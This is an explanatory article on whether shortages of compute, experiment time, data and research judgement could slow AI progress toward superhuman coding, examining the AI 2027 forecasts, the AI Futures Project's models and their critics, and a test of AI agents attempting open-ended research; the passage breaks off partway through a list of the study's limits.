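# How research bottlenecks could delay superhuman AI coding

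## What the forecasts predict and what could slow them

AI companies use their own models to help develop the next ones. One of the main disputes in AI forecasting is how much this can speed up the field. If AI takes over programming and AI research speeds up to match, machines could overtake people at most intellectual work within a few years. But research also needs computing power ("compute"), time for experiments to finish, training data and good judgement about what to try, and faster programming doesn't directly supply any of these. According to the bottleneck argument, shortages of these inputs will make progress slower than in the boldest forecasts.

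### The AI 2027 scenario

Much of the debate responds to AI 2027, a month-by-month story of the near future published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander reworked the prose. The group also ran a tabletop exercise in which players take over the story just after an American company has built a superhuman coder. It ran this exercise more than 30 times.

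The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without its AI tools, and by the start of 2027 three times as fast. In March 2027 it reaches the superhuman coder milestone. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as the point when a company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones are worth doing.

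The authors' central estimates were later than March 2027. In April 2025, after allowing for factors outside their models, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic gave 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch gave 2033. The models did make 2027 one of the most likely single years. In December 2025 the group released a new model with a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that can take over all the coding work of a leading AI project. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full coding automation three to five years later than the old model did, in large part because its authors now expect smaller speed-ups along the way.

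The original dates depend heavily on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's 80% time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The horizon measures the human labour in a task, not how long an AI can work unattended, a common misreading that METR (2026) corrects in a note on the measure's limits. The AI may need only a few minutes for the same task. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster from 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic extended that trend until it reached tasks long enough to imply a superhuman coder. They expected the doublings to get faster, partly because AI would do more of the research and partly because going from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than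 going from one-day to two-day tasks.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) predict much faster progress after the milestone. They estimate how long human researchers alone, with no extra computing power for training, would need to get from each milestone to the next. They then divide that time by a research progress multiplier, which is how many times as fast algorithms improve with AI help as without it.

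| Milestone | Date in the story | Median forecast if the superhuman coder comes in March 2027 (80% range) | Research progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Mar 2027 | n/a | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher: matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | Aug 2027 | Jul 2027 (Mar 2027 to Mar 2028) | 25 | 19 years |
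| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researcher | Nov 2027 | Nov 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence: vastly better than people at every cognitive task | Dec 2027 | Apr 2028 (Jun 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 | n/a |

Work that would take humans four years takes about four months, because the multiplier rises from 5 towards 25 as the work proceeds. This is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and the better software speeds up the next improvement, without new hardware. Kokotajlo and Lifland focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip takes a long time to produce at scale. Their ranges are very wide, and they say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

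### One research cycle

Following a single idea through an AI company helps show where such a process might stall. Suppose a team suspects that changing its training method would let a model learn from fewer examples.

Coming up with the idea takes little labour but a lot of judgement, because someone must choose it over dozens of others. An engineer then changes the training code, adds the measurements, and does some small runs to catch bugs. This step is almost all labour, with a little compute, and is the one a superhuman coder would nearly eliminate.

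The team then runs an experiment, training one small model with the change and one without it on a cluster, a large group of linked chips. The experiment takes compute and calendar time, and it also requires training data and a test good enough to show which model is better. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch of a typical month, each team completes about one small training run a week.

Reading the result again takes labour and judgement. The gain may be noise, a side effect of a bug, or something that vanishes in bigger models. If the team believes the gain is real, it runs a larger test, which takes more compute and more days. The changes that survive go into the final training run. That run uses most of the project's compute and all its training data, and it can't be finished overnight, however good the coding is.

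Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test ideas, rather than to do final training runs or serve users. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch, hardly any of it sits idle, because the chips run one team's experiments while another team writes code. So if every team finished its code tomorrow instead of next week, few machines would be free, and the teams would mostly wait in a longer queue.

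Kokotajlo and Lifland build this into their forecast. They suppose that a superhuman coder speeds up coding about 100-fold, and then estimate how much of that reaches research as a whole:

- A company could give all its experiment compute to its best project for a while, because the next experiment would be ready as soon as the last one finished (1.5 to 3 times as fast).
- Teams could look for smaller experiments that answer the same question (1.2 to 2 times).
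- They could catch bugs before a run and stop failed runs early (1.2 to 2 times).
- They could test more things in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5 times).
- Against this, copies of one AI share the same blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).

Multiplying these guesses gives about 5.8, which the forecasters round down to 5. Most of the gain comes from using compute better. By their estimate, at least 95% of the coding speed-up does not translate into faster research, and they disagree with the sceptics about how much of it does.

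### The bottleneck argument

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Better AI models require several inputs: labour, experiment compute, calendar time, data and judgement.
2. AI that is good at coding mainly adds to one of them, the labour of writing and running code.
3. Extra coding labour can make up for a shortage of the others only in part.
4. The supply of the others does not grow much faster just because coding has become cheap.
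5. Therefore research speeds up by much less than coding does, and each further gain in coding speed adds less than the one before.
6. Forecasts that reach superhuman coding, or superintelligence, within a few years depend on research speeding up a great deal.
7. Therefore those forecasts are too early, too fast, or both.

Few people dispute the first premise. Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert gives a strong version of the second in the Interconnects essay *State of play of AI progress*, which explains why he does not expect the scenario to come true. He argues that speed-ups on that scale would require inefficient use of compute and the difficulty of writing code to be the only things holding research back, when much of the work is exploring data and building intuitions. He also doubts that companies short of compute would give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers.

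The argument depends most on the third premise. Critics often defend it with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI cannot speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this cap holds only if each cycle is worth the same as before. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double progress even if running them took half of everyone's time and got no faster. The logic is sound, but it assumes an AI with superior judgement, which the definition of a superhuman coder does not require. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that the first one would have at least the judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, which would help but would not lift the cap by itself. The reply therefore supports the later rows of the table more than it supports the 5 in the first row.

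The conclusion is that superhuman coding will arrive later than forecast and that progress will accelerate less once it has arrived. People often argue for one of these claims with evidence that bears on the other.

When superhuman AI coding arrives depends on how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding. Suppose the milestone is four years away at the ordinary pace. If AI help raises the average pace by 30%, it arrives after about three years and one month. If bottlenecks cancel that help completely, it arrives after four years, a delay of eleven months. The delay cannot exceed the time AI help would have saved, because human research and growth in compute continue regardless. A programming error in the original forecast shows how much these speed-ups can matter. Lifland and Jurkovic found that their code had overstated the speed-ups on the way to the milestone. In their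 example, it gave roughly a threefold speed-up at the halfway point, where they had intended less than twofold. The error moved the model's median date by about nine months.

Slower research could cause a much longer delay after the milestone. The table estimates that getting from the superhuman to the superintelligent AI researcher would take 19 years of human-only work. That would take nine months at 25 times the human pace, but more than six years at three times.

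Some evidence bears on when superhuman coding will arrive, and some on how fast progress will be afterwards. A study of engineers using present tools helps with the first question, but coding still fills much of their week, so it provides little evidence about a company where coding takes no time. A shortage of training data for very long programming tasks could delay the superhuman coder for years without limiting what it did afterwards. Scarce compute for experiments may barely affect today's staff but could slow progress once superhuman coding arrives. In the story, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top coders working at 30 times human speed, all competing for the same chips. A forecaster can therefore consistently expect superhuman coding soon followed by slow progress, or a long wait followed by very rapid progress.

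### Three measures of speed-up

Claims that AI makes research "twice as fast" can refer to at least three quantities. Researcher uplift is the ratio of the research work a person gets done with AI to what they get done without it. The research progress multiplier measures only how fast algorithms improve, with computing power held fixed. The overall pace is how fast model capabilities rise from all causes, including growth in computing power.

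A single tool shows how far they can diverge. Take an engineer who spends half her time coding, and a tool that lets her produce 2.25 times as much code in that time but helps with nothing else. METR (2026), in a note on researcher uplift at Anthropic, uses a standard formula from economics for such cases:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If β, the share of a researcher's time that goes to coding, is one half, her output is multiplied by the square root of 2.25, so her researcher uplift is 1.5. Extra code adds less to her output when the thinking that goes with it has not also increased.

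Her colleagues all get the same tool, but the company has no additional chips for experiments. Lifland and Jurkovic guess that, after accounting for compute bottlenecks, a 50% productivity gain of this kind might make algorithmic progress about 15% faster, which is a research progress multiplier of 1.15.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) measures progress in algorithms and hardware together as "effective compute", which is how much more computing power the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model. Suppose that in an ordinary year growing compute contributes one doubling of effective compute and better algorithms contribute another, which fits Jurkovic's assumption that algorithms supplied half of progress in 2024. With the tool, algorithms contribute 1.15 doublings and compute still contributes one, so the total is 2.15 instead of 2 and the overall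 pace is 1.075 times the old one. So a real 50% gain for the engineer brings a year's worth of progress forward by about 25 days. By the same arithmetic, the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 on algorithmic progress would make the overall pace three times the old one.

Estimates differ on how much higher staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, thinks that 40 times faster labour would do much more than double it. The gap between the two measures is already wide. The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, reports METR's findings that Anthropic staff with the best internal model estimated their own productivity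 at about 12 times the unaided level, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

### Pauses and regulation

Superhuman coding could also arrive later than forecast for reasons other than bottlenecks, such as governments restricting training or companies choosing to hold back. In their forecasts, Lifland and Jurkovic assume no slowdown by governments or companies, no large catastrophe and no significant disruption of supply chains. Even a delay of years would not be evidence of a research bottleneck if it happened because the leading companies had agreed to stop.

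AI companies might slow down deliberately. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. If anything, such a call counts against the bottleneck argument, since there is little point in asking companies to slow down if a lack of chips or data is about to slow them anyway.

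Some cases are hard to classify. A blockade or export ban that cut off the supply of chips would be a political event, and Lifland and Jurkovic's assumptions exclude it, but researchers would experience it as an ordinary shortage of compute.

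## How forecast models turn research speed into a date

In its timelines models of April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project estimates how much progress AI still needs and how fast that progress will come. Research bottlenecks mostly affect the speed, but the dates depend at least as much on the amount of progress needed.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

In the simpler of the April model's two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic start from the 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and assume it doubles every 4.5 months. This is between METR's doubling times of seven months for 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024.

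The forecasters then have to decide how long a horizon an AI would need to count as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's central guess is 1.5 months of human work, while Lifland's is ten years. Lifland thinks six months would be enough if METR measured horizons on a company's real projects with its best engineers. His estimate is much longer because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people whose times METR recorded were often neither top experts nor familiar with the code. His 80% range runs from one month to 1,200 years.

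The shape of the trend matters too. Lifland gives a 45% chance that every doubling takes as long as the last, a 45% chance that each takes 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's odds are similar. Their central values imply these waits from March 2025, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
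|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |

The 10% saving cuts Lifland's estimate from about six years to three. The forecasters then add four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies' internal models are ahead of the public ones METR tested.

### Saturating a benchmark and crossing the gaps

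Lifland puts more weight on the other method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that human experts have also attempted. He and Jurkovic treat the benchmark as saturated when an AI averages 1.5, roughly what they think the best human could score in eight hours. The best AI score at the time was about 0.6. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, and the curve reaches 1.5 in 2026.

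An AI with that score would still be far from replacing a company's engineers. So the forecasters listed what it would lack and estimated how many months it would take to close each gap at the 2024 rate of progress. The table gives their median estimates.

| Gap left after RE-Bench | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
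| Vague goals and no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The actual projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Enough speed and low enough cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything not listed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The medians add up to about 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for FutureSearch. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* endorses the method, and FutureSearch's later date comes largely from bigger gaps. The forecasts differ most on vague goals. FutureSearch's forecasters note that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores at least 25 times an hour, while human experts did so about three times. An AI that succeeds by trying things and checking the score may do much worse on a project that has no score. They also warn that AI may need synthetic training data to handle large codebases, and that this data could be extremely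 hard to generate. This is one of the few places where a shortage of data enters the April model.

*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which skills a job requires, so new gaps tend to appear once AI has crossed the ones forecasters listed. A reply concedes that this has happened before, but argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the real goal. The forecasts do include time for unlisted gaps, but only 5.5 months in Lifland's and three in Jurkovic's. If the objection is right, these figures are the most likely to be too small.

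### Dividing the work by a multiplier

Each method estimates how many months the work would take at the 2024 pace. The forecasters then shorten that time to allow for AI help. Jurkovic guesses that the AI tools of 2022–2024 multiplied the pace of research progress by 1.03 to 1.3, and that the multiplier will be 1.05 to 1.6 when an AI saturates RE-Bench. For the superhuman coder, he uses a multiplier of 5.5 (80% range 2 to 20) and Lifland uses 8.5 (2.5 to 40), both higher than the 5 in the takeoff forecast.

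The multiplier rises gradually on the way to the superhuman coder. If x is the fraction of the work already done, v₀ the multiplier at the start and v₁ the multiplier at the end, the intended formula is:

v(x) = 1 + (v₀ − 1) × [(v₁ − 1) / (v₀ − 1)]^x

Since growth in compute supplies half of progress, multiplying research speed by v makes the overall pace (v + 1)/2 times that of 2024. Suppose the remaining work would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, and v rises from 1.1 to 8.5 as the work proceeds. Halfway through the work, v is 1.87 and the overall pace is 1.43 times that of 2024. The work takes 39 months in total.

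If bottlenecks hold the final multiplier to 3, the same work takes 47 months, and with no AI help it takes 60. Cutting the final multiplier by almost two-thirds adds only eight months because most of the acceleration comes near the end. How early the multiplier starts to rise matters just as much. A programming error in the original code made it rise too soon, so work that would take 60 months without AI help took 31.

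The April version has no separate terms for scarce compute or slow experiments. They affect the forecast only through the forecasters' guesses about the multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland show how they make such a guess in their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher. They start with informal polls that asked researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 60% of their current speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lower to 40% for staff at leading AI companies. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought, and they extrapolate that such a researcher would keep 22% of the 30-fold gain, a speedup of about 7 times. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then roughly halve the result because copies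 of one AI think alike. This gives 26, close to the 25 they settled on.

They also tried multiplying separate speed-ups together, the method they had used to get a speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder. For the superhuman AI researcher, this gave a speed-up of 417, which they rejected as too high. They acknowledge that this is a reason to think the 5 is too high as well.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects to the division itself, because squeezing more than a century of human-only work into about a year leaves almost no room for tasks that AI can't speed up. The essay lists work that goes beyond designing and running experiments, such as cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Kokotajlo replied that the estimates already allow for bottlenecks. The essay's author conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones, since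 a superhuman AI researcher would have to be good at practically all of these tasks. That makes the later multipliers easier to defend, but it also means that the milestone arrives only when AI masters the task that is hardest for it, which makes the human-only time harder to estimate.

### titotal's criticism and the authors' changes

Lifland revised the timelines model in May 2025, after suggestions from Peter Johnson. The most important change was to add diminishing returns to research. In the April version, permanently doubling research effort made software efficiency grow twice as fast forever. The authors had not noticed they were assuming this. In the May version, each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, so further gains take more and more work. This change alone moved Lifland's median 13 months later in the horizon method and 8 months later in the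 gaps method. All the changes together moved the medians 18 and 15 months later, respectively.

A longer critique came from titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, who wrote most of it before seeing the revision. The main target was the accelerating version of the trend. If the first doubling takes T months and each one takes a fraction a less than the last, the horizon after t months is:

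H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

At t = T/a the bracket reaches zero and the horizon becomes infinite. With T at 4.5 months and a at 0.1, this happens after 45 months, whatever the starting and required horizons are. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's median moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still in 2026. The April version also treated the value of a as certain, although few numbers in the model matter more.

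titotal also fitted other accelerating curves to METR's data. Two of them matched the data about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data alone therefore can't tell a forecaster which curve to use. Finally, titotal ran the multiplier formula backwards. It implied that AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic himself guessed that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3–30%.

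Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that such a forecast has to include guesses about important things nobody has measured, and that they knew of no better model. They defended the accelerating trend by arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. Without that acceleration, they said, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would fall significantly but stay above 10%. Lifland responded to the nanosecond test by saying that anyone who starts the trend so low should give a lower chance that it is already accelerating. His May version accounts for this by making the chance of acceleration rise as horizons lengthen.

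The reply's case for using guesses is reasonable, since no one has data on AI doing year-long tasks. Its case for the choice of curve is weaker, and the authors admit that choice is fairly arbitrary.

The forecasters paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They withdrew one argument for acceleration, based on the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, and agreed that a graph they had shared on social media did not represent the model's typical results. Their December 2025 correction for the programming error also addresses the backwards test. In the corrected formula, the multiplier gets closer to 1 at earlier dates but never falls below it.

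### How the AI Futures Model works

AI Futures Project's December model has separate terms for coding labour, experiment compute and research taste. It still extrapolates METR's time horizons, but against effective compute instead of calendar time. If research slows or chips are scarce, horizons in the model grow more slowly.

The calculation begins with coding. As effective compute rises, AI can take over more of the coding tasks in AI research and becomes more efficient at those it already does. Plentiful labour on one task does little to offset a shortage on another, so a few tasks that only people can do will slow coding as a whole.

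Coding labour L and experiment compute C then combine into X, the rate at which the company completes experiments:

X = [α × C^(ζρ) + (1 − α) × L^(λρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight on compute. The default λ is 0.5, so four times as many coders count as only twice the labour, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. The default ζ is 0.65, so ten times the compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. The median ρ is −0.155, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and 0.87 is low enough that no amount of coding can fully make up for scarce compute.

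As an illustration, if coding labour and compute both equal 1 today and have equal weight, 100 times the coding labour yields 2.9 times as many experiments, and 10,000 times yields 6.7 times as many. Ten times the compute with no extra coding labour yields about twice as many. The forecasters are very unsure how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research, and their 90% range runs from 2 to 201 times.

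Research taste T determines how much the company learns from each experiment, and total research effort is T × X. The modellers set taste at 1 for the median human researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. AI replaces the researchers with the worst taste first, so the company's average taste rises slowly until AI overtakes nearly everyone. Because taste multiplies the number of experiments, better taste can speed up progress even when that number has stopped growing.

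Research effort then improves software efficiency S, and together with training compute this determines effective compute E:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

E = (training compute) × S

A positive β means ideas get harder to find. Each time software efficiency E doubles, research effort has to rise by a factor of 2^β to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. The higher E then feeds back into the start of the calculation, where it lets AI automate more coding and improves the AI's taste.

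After full automation, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating if each doubling of effective compute brings more than β doublings of taste. This happens in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters. With his median parameters and no other source of improvement, each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last. In the April 2025 takeoff forecast, each doubling took about 30% less time than the last.

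The two models treat the main bottlenecks as follows:

| Bottleneck | Timelines model, April 2025 | AI Futures Model, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute | Part of the guessed multiplier | Its own term, C |
| Waiting for experiments | Part of the guessed multiplier | No term for waiting, but ζ lowers the value of running more experiments at once |
| Growth in total compute | Halves from 2029 | A projected path, slower than in the old model |
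| Training data | No term, though FutureSearch considered it when sizing the gaps | No term; data improves in step with algorithms |
| Research taste | Part of the guessed multiplier | Its own term, T |
| Ideas getting harder to find | Missing until the May revision | β |

The model's largest omission is data. Its median date for the automated coder is late 2030, but Lifland moves his own to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and for mistakes he hasn't found. Other omitted factors could speed up progress, at least after the automated coder arrives. A company with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, and AI could speed up the design and production of chips.

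Some doubts are about the equations themselves. The values for labour and compute come from asking people how they would fare with, for example, ten times the compute, but the model applies these values to conditions nobody has worked in. One reader who discussed the model with its authors pointed out that a superhuman researcher might find ways to run the same experiments with less compute, which would weaken the bottleneck. The same reader also questioned the coding term. AI may already write most of the code at some companies, but if much of that code is low-value and would not otherwise have been written, AI has replaced less human labour than the volume suggests.

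### What moves the date most

With each model's parameters at their medians and an accelerating trend in both, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 in the old horizon method and in December 2031 in the new model. AI Futures Project attributes the five years to four changes:

- Less help from AI before the milestone, because of diminishing returns and lower multipliers (about two years).
- Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce (about one year).
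- Including experiment compute at all (about one year).
- New parameter estimates, mostly about time horizons (about one year).

About four of the five years therefore come from slower research or scarcer inputs. Part of that is due to correcting the programming error, which accounts for half of the reduction in the multipliers.

A single assumption about time horizons can move the date by as much as all of these together. The new model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the one before. At a setting of 1, every doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. When Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential trend and kept his other parameters fixed, the forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. A commenter who set the parameter to 1 got 2042, probably because the other settings differed from Kokotajlo's. The current doubling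 time and the horizon needed also matter a great deal. With doublings about every four months, Kokotajlo's plain exponential reaches the automated coder in 2030. He is unsure whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether a 100-year horizon would be needed.

None of these three settings describes a research bottleneck. Two people could agree about compute, experiments and research taste and still expect the automated coder a decade apart, because they disagree about what success on METR's tasks implies for longer and messier work. The bottleneck settings matter more after the automated coder arrives. The time from then to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and also on how much a shortage of experiment compute slows research.

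Kokotajlo is uneasy about relying so heavily on time horizons, partly because METR's tasks get more expensive to build as they get longer. He would instead extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding if high-quality studies had measured it every six months for the past few years.

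## Research tasks that AI does not speed up

Faster coding does not speed up the rest of a researcher's job. As coding takes less time, the other tasks make up a larger share of the total, so further coding speedups save less time.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law shows how much this matters. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

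Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 40 of them spent coding, and AI makes the coding 10 times as fast. The coding then takes four hours and the other work still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours, a speed-up of 1.56 times. Even if the coding took no time, the project would take 60 hours, a speed-up of 1.67 times.

The formula also implies that a very large speed-up is possible only if very little of the work stays at its old speed. For the multipliers in AI 2027, the table gives the most hours in a 40-hour week that such work could fill if everything else became instant.

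| Milestone | Research progress multiplier | Most time left for tasks at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | about 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | about 1 minute |

Amdahl's law assumes that the work itself stays the same, so that each project needs as much code and as many decisions as before, and researchers learn as much from it.

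### The dispute over AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland reject that assumption, because better-chosen experiments could make up for slow ones. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that progress is not simply good choices multiplied by fast execution. For example, a company with no reliable way to score a model's answers to subjective questions will struggle to improve those answers, however well it does everything else. The essay also predicts that AI will become good at choosing experiments long after it becomes good at running them, which would be too late to help with the early speed-ups.

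Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied with an example from pure mathematics, which he assumes needs no computing power. Suppose someone copied the minds of the 1,000 best mathematicians into software, made a billion copies of each, and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed. He would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast. Mathematicians do many kinds of work too, but the copies could do all of it, so none of it would stay at human speed. He argues that the same holds for the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition can do the whole job of the best human researcher.

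The essay's author then proposed a harder case, in which AI is hardly better than people at ten of the 200 activities in AI research, and those ten make up 1% of the work. Amdahl's law would then cap the speed-up at 100 times. Greenblatt answered that an AI no better than a person at those ten activities would still do them 30 times as fast, which raises the cap to 3,000 times. The essay's author pointed out that speed doesn't help if the AI's output is too poor to use. However, an AI with that weakness would not yet count as a superhuman AI researcher.

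Greenblatt accepts that tasks AI can't do would still hold back research at the superhuman coder stage, but doubts this changes the overall forecast much. He also thinks AI 2027's multipliers are too high and its estimates of how long humans alone would take are somewhat too long.

Lifland argued that people can change which tasks they spend time on. When coding takes less time, a team can write code it would previously have skipped, such as extra checks for bugs. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Amdahl's law is the case where the elasticity is zero and extra code can't replace any other work. In the 100-hour example, an elasticity of 0.5 would raise the speed-up from 1.56 to 1.9, and the limit with instant coding from 1.67 to 2.8. An elasticity of 1, which METR's formula for researcher uplift assumes, gives a speed-up of 2.5 and no limit as coding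 gets faster. Neither side had measured this elasticity for AI research.

### Lambert's case against runaway progress

Nathan Lambert mainly questions whether AI can do some parts of research at all. In his 2025 essay for Interconnects, he argued that AI improves models by trial and error against narrow targets such as test scores, which produces useful but small gains. He doubts this approach would have led anyone to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, or to scale up the training method behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

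Lambert gives an example from his work on Tülu 3, a family of open models. A small set of artificial examples, meant to teach the model to follow instructions, also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find that the team could not have reached by steadily raising a score.

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that AI progress will run away, although he writes that superhuman coding assistants are making formidable engineering problems approachable and expects a year or more of rapid progress. For runaway progress, AI would have to keep improving itself, with each round bringing bigger gains than the last and no loss of efficiency. He expects a large loss, because adding more agents and compute to a problem leads to more repeated work. He thinks that in a few years people will look back and see progress that was closer to linear than exponential.

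The first source of loss on Lambert's list is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents can already reduce a model's prediction error on test data, but users may not find the resulting model any more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. He says that over 90% of the challenge in post-training, the later stage of training that makes a model useful, is gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at other things.

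Lambert trains models for a living, but he offers few measurements to support this judgement. He borrows the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and supports it by quoting a summary of a patent study, in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence is weak because patents across a whole economy are a poor guide to a single field with fast-growing budgets. Lambert also already describes coding assistants as superhuman, so his argument is much more relevant to the pace of progress after superhuman coding than to when it will arrive.

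### Whether research taste comes later than coding

Lambert and the critics of AI 2027 both expect AI to lag in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. This matters because better taste gets more out of the same chips. Greenblatt guesses that the median employee of an AI company is 10 times worse at using compute than the best one. Extrapolating beyond the human range, he thinks much better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. The AI Futures Project's December model has a much smaller gap between people, 3.7 times, but it counts only taste.

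Lifland expects AI to automate coding and research at around the same time. Developers can train AI on short coding tasks because a computer can check the answer immediately. A coding project that takes months has no such check on most of its intermediate steps, and its goals are often vague. An AI that could handle such a project would need much of the judgement that research requires.

If Lifland is right, the bottlenecks described by Amdahl's law would slow research less once the superhuman coder arrives. But the superhuman coder would also be harder to build, because long coding projects would require skills that short, automatically graded exercises don't teach.

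### A test on two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents can carry out a research project without a person directing them. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data going into a model for tables has shifted from what the model expects. The agents could not look up the answers, and the two papers' authors graded the results.

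Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for graphics chips, full web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. The researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Before the test, the median forecast from 12 of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better.

The engineering went better than the collaborators expected. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Instead, the agents repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People stepped in only to deal with problems in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The authors also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own early ones.

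The agents then dropped those ideas after weak tests. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other considered six approaches, ruled them all out within 14 hours on small or artificial tests, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

The agents responded to criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

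Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model and agent software. This agent found and used a real dataset that contained a shift, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses. That left little for a proper test of the one it chose, and this agent, too, contributed nothing new.

The study has serious limits:

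- It covers only two papers, and both were chosen for their open-ended questions.
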